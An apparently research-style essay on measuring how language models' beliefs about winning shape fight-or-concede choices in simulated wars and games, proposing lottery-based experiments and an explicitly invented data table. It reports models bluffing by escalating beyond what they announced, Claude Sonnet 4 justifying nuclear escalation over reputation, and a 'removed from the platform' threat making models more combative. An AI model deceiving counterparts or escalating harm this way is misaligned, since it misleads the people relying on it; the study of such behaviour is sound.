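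The list of possible actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make giving in hard to learn, or that the models feared for their reputations. The game's scoring may be a simpler explanation. Players won by gaining territory and got nothing for conceding. With an offer of zero and no points deducted for war damage, the fight threshold is also zero, so even a player with a 2% chance of winning should keep fighting. The prompts did describe the horrors at stake, which could have given a model a reason to stop, but its choices can't show how much weight it gave them.

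None of these experiments takes all four measures of win probability. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses a judge model to check players' reasoning against odds calculated by an outside program, not against the players' own estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) came closer by recording both stated odds and choices. They found that models accepted or declined coding contracts roughly in line with their overconfident estimates, but a coding task has no opponent.

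| Study | Belief recorded | Choice recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | stated chance of winning the hand | fold, check, call or raise |
| Kingston and colleagues | stated belief about the opponent's hidden information | each move |
| Sobotka and colleagues | stated and decoded beliefs about hidden facts | each move |
| Payne | forecast of the opponent's next move | escalate, hold or concede |
| Prasad and Nguyen | stated chance of winning the debate | none |
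| Barkan and colleagues | stated chance of success | accept or decline a contract |

### What a choice reflects besides belief

A model's reluctance to use force can make its win probability look too low. Suppose its estimate in the invented contest is 70%, but its reluctance to attack lowers its switching point by another 15 points. It switches at 70 − 20 − 15 = 35, and an observer who uses the simple formula will infer a win probability of 55%. Payne thinks such reluctance explains why GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games. He attributes it to training on human ratings, which may reward peaceful answers, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline, where it escalated far more, and Payne concludes that time pressure can overcome the trained restraint.

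But a deadline also gives a player that is behind less reason to hold back. In an open-ended game, that player can hold back and hope to recover later, while on the last turn holding back means losing for certain. A player whose beliefs and reluctance to escalate stayed the same would therefore escalate more at a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines also came with different scenarios, so the games don't isolate the effect of time pressure.

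A prompt can make a model more combative without changing its chances of winning. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models in a group discussion that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model scored their contributions for behavior such as boasting and personal attacks. The average score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 when four leading models wrote persuasive essays, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual questions. Ma and colleagues studied tone and answer quality, so their results don't show whether the models also became less willing to concede. The added sentences changed both the wording and the stakes, and either could have caused the increase.

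Concern for reputation has the opposite effect from reluctance. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 justified a large escalation by saying that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". If a model would lose 10 points of reputation by conceding, it will turn down any offer below 42 even with a 52% win probability, so it looks like a model with a 62% chance. Doubt about whether the opponent will honor a settlement has the same effect, and Fearon considers it one of the main reasons that rational states fight.

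Bluffing breaks the link between odds and choices more thoroughly. Suppose the opponent backs down 30% of the time when it sees the model prepare to fight, leaving the model with the whole prize at no cost. A model with only a 40% chance of winning an actual fight then expects

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (40 − 20) = 44

from contesting, which is better than an offer of 40. An observer who ignored the bluff would conclude that the model gave itself more than a 60% chance. Stated odds that the opponent can see may be part of the bluff too. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

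A model may also reason differently when it believes its opponent is a copy. Suppose each side in the invented contest can fight or concede. If both concede, they split the prize, and if only one fights, it takes everything. Fighting is then better for each side whatever the other does. But a model that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 50 from both conceding with 30 from both fighting, and concedes. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Either way, the concession isn't evidence of how good the model thinks it is.

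Payne's games between copies of the same model don't show whether models reason like this. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fought a nuclear war that ended in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pairing played only once, and GPT-5.2 was also restrained in its other open-ended games.

### A test that would separate belief from the rest

The experimenter needs to know the true odds of each contest. One way to measure them is to have two copies of a model play a simple game in which one side starts with a handicap, such as fewer points. A thousand games at each handicap would give the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. The model choosing whether to fight or concede sees the rules and the handicap but not the win rate.

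The experimenter then repeats each fight-or-concede choice as a lottery, with the same prize, cost and offers, but a machine decides the winner using stated odds. Suppose the model switches at an offer of 42 both in the contest and in a lottery that gives it a 70% chance of winning. Its revealed belief is then 70%, although the formula would give 62%. The 8-point gap comes from caution about risk or a misreading of the payoffs, which affects both choices equally. In the matching method from the second section, the model chooses between a contest and a lottery, while here it makes the same kind of decision in both cases.

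This comparison follows experiments with people. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had participants decide whether to enter a market that could reward only some of the entrants. Entrants were ranked at random in some rounds and by their performance on a test of skill in others. More people entered when skill decided the ranking, although the payoffs were the same. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, so the researchers could check whether they entered only because they expected little competition. In *Overconfident: Do You Put Your Money On It?*, Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005) had people choose between a skill test that rewarded the better half and a lottery with even odds. People tended to choose the test when the task was easy and the lottery when it was hard. Models might show a similar reversal, so the handicapped games should include some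 that the model finds difficult.

The lottery doesn't remove motives that exist only when there is an opponent, so the experimenter has to vary those one at a time at the same handicap:

- describe the game as a war in one version and as a board game in another;
- let future opponents see the choice, or keep it secret;
- allow the opponent to back down, or make it fight;
- say that the opponent is a copy, or a different program that wins equally often.

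The true odds are the same in both versions of each pair, so a change in the switch point measures how much the added motive affects the model's choice. If the model refuses offers up to 42 in the board game but only up to 27 in the war, its reluctance to use force may account for the 15-point difference. The war description might instead have lowered the model's estimate of its odds, but then its stated odds, token probabilities and wagers should have fallen too.

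The experimenter takes those three measures in separate conversations, averages several answers for each, and infers the revealed belief from the model's choices at other offers in the same contest. For each measure, the experimenter takes half of the contests, fits the formula that Smolin and Wilder used, and predicts the choices in the other half. The prediction must also be more accurate than one based on the offer alone, because any model that prefers more points to fewer will concede more often as the offer rises.

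### An invented data set

The numbers below are made up. They describe six handicapped games, each with a prize of 100, a cost of 20 and an offer of 40, so the fight threshold is 60%. The revealed beliefs come from a few choices at other offers. The invented model moves first in games B, D and F, and it overestimates the advantage of doing so.

| Game | True win rate | Stated odds | Token probability | Wager | Revealed belief | Choice at 40 |
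|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 45% | 30% | 35% | 35% | concede |
| B | 35% | 70% | 35% | 55% | 65% | fight |
| C | 45% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% | concede |
| D | 55% | 75% | 55% | 70% | 70% | fight |
| E | 65% | 55% | 65% | 65% | 65% | concede |
| F | 75% | 85% | 80% | 80% | 85% | fight |
| Average error (points) | | 16.7 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | |
| Choices predicted | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | |

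The token probabilities are by far the closest to the true win rates, but they predict the model's choices no better than a coin flip. The stated odds are the least accurate, yet they predict every choice. No single threshold lets the token probabilities predict more than four of the six choices, because they don't reflect the model's mistake about moving first, which drives its decisions.

An opponent deciding whether to make an offer should therefore use the stated odds, because they better predict what the model will do. An owner who wants the model to choose well should use the token probabilities instead. Following them would mean fighting only games E and F, which would bring an average total of 260 points over the six games, compared with 225 for the model's own choices.
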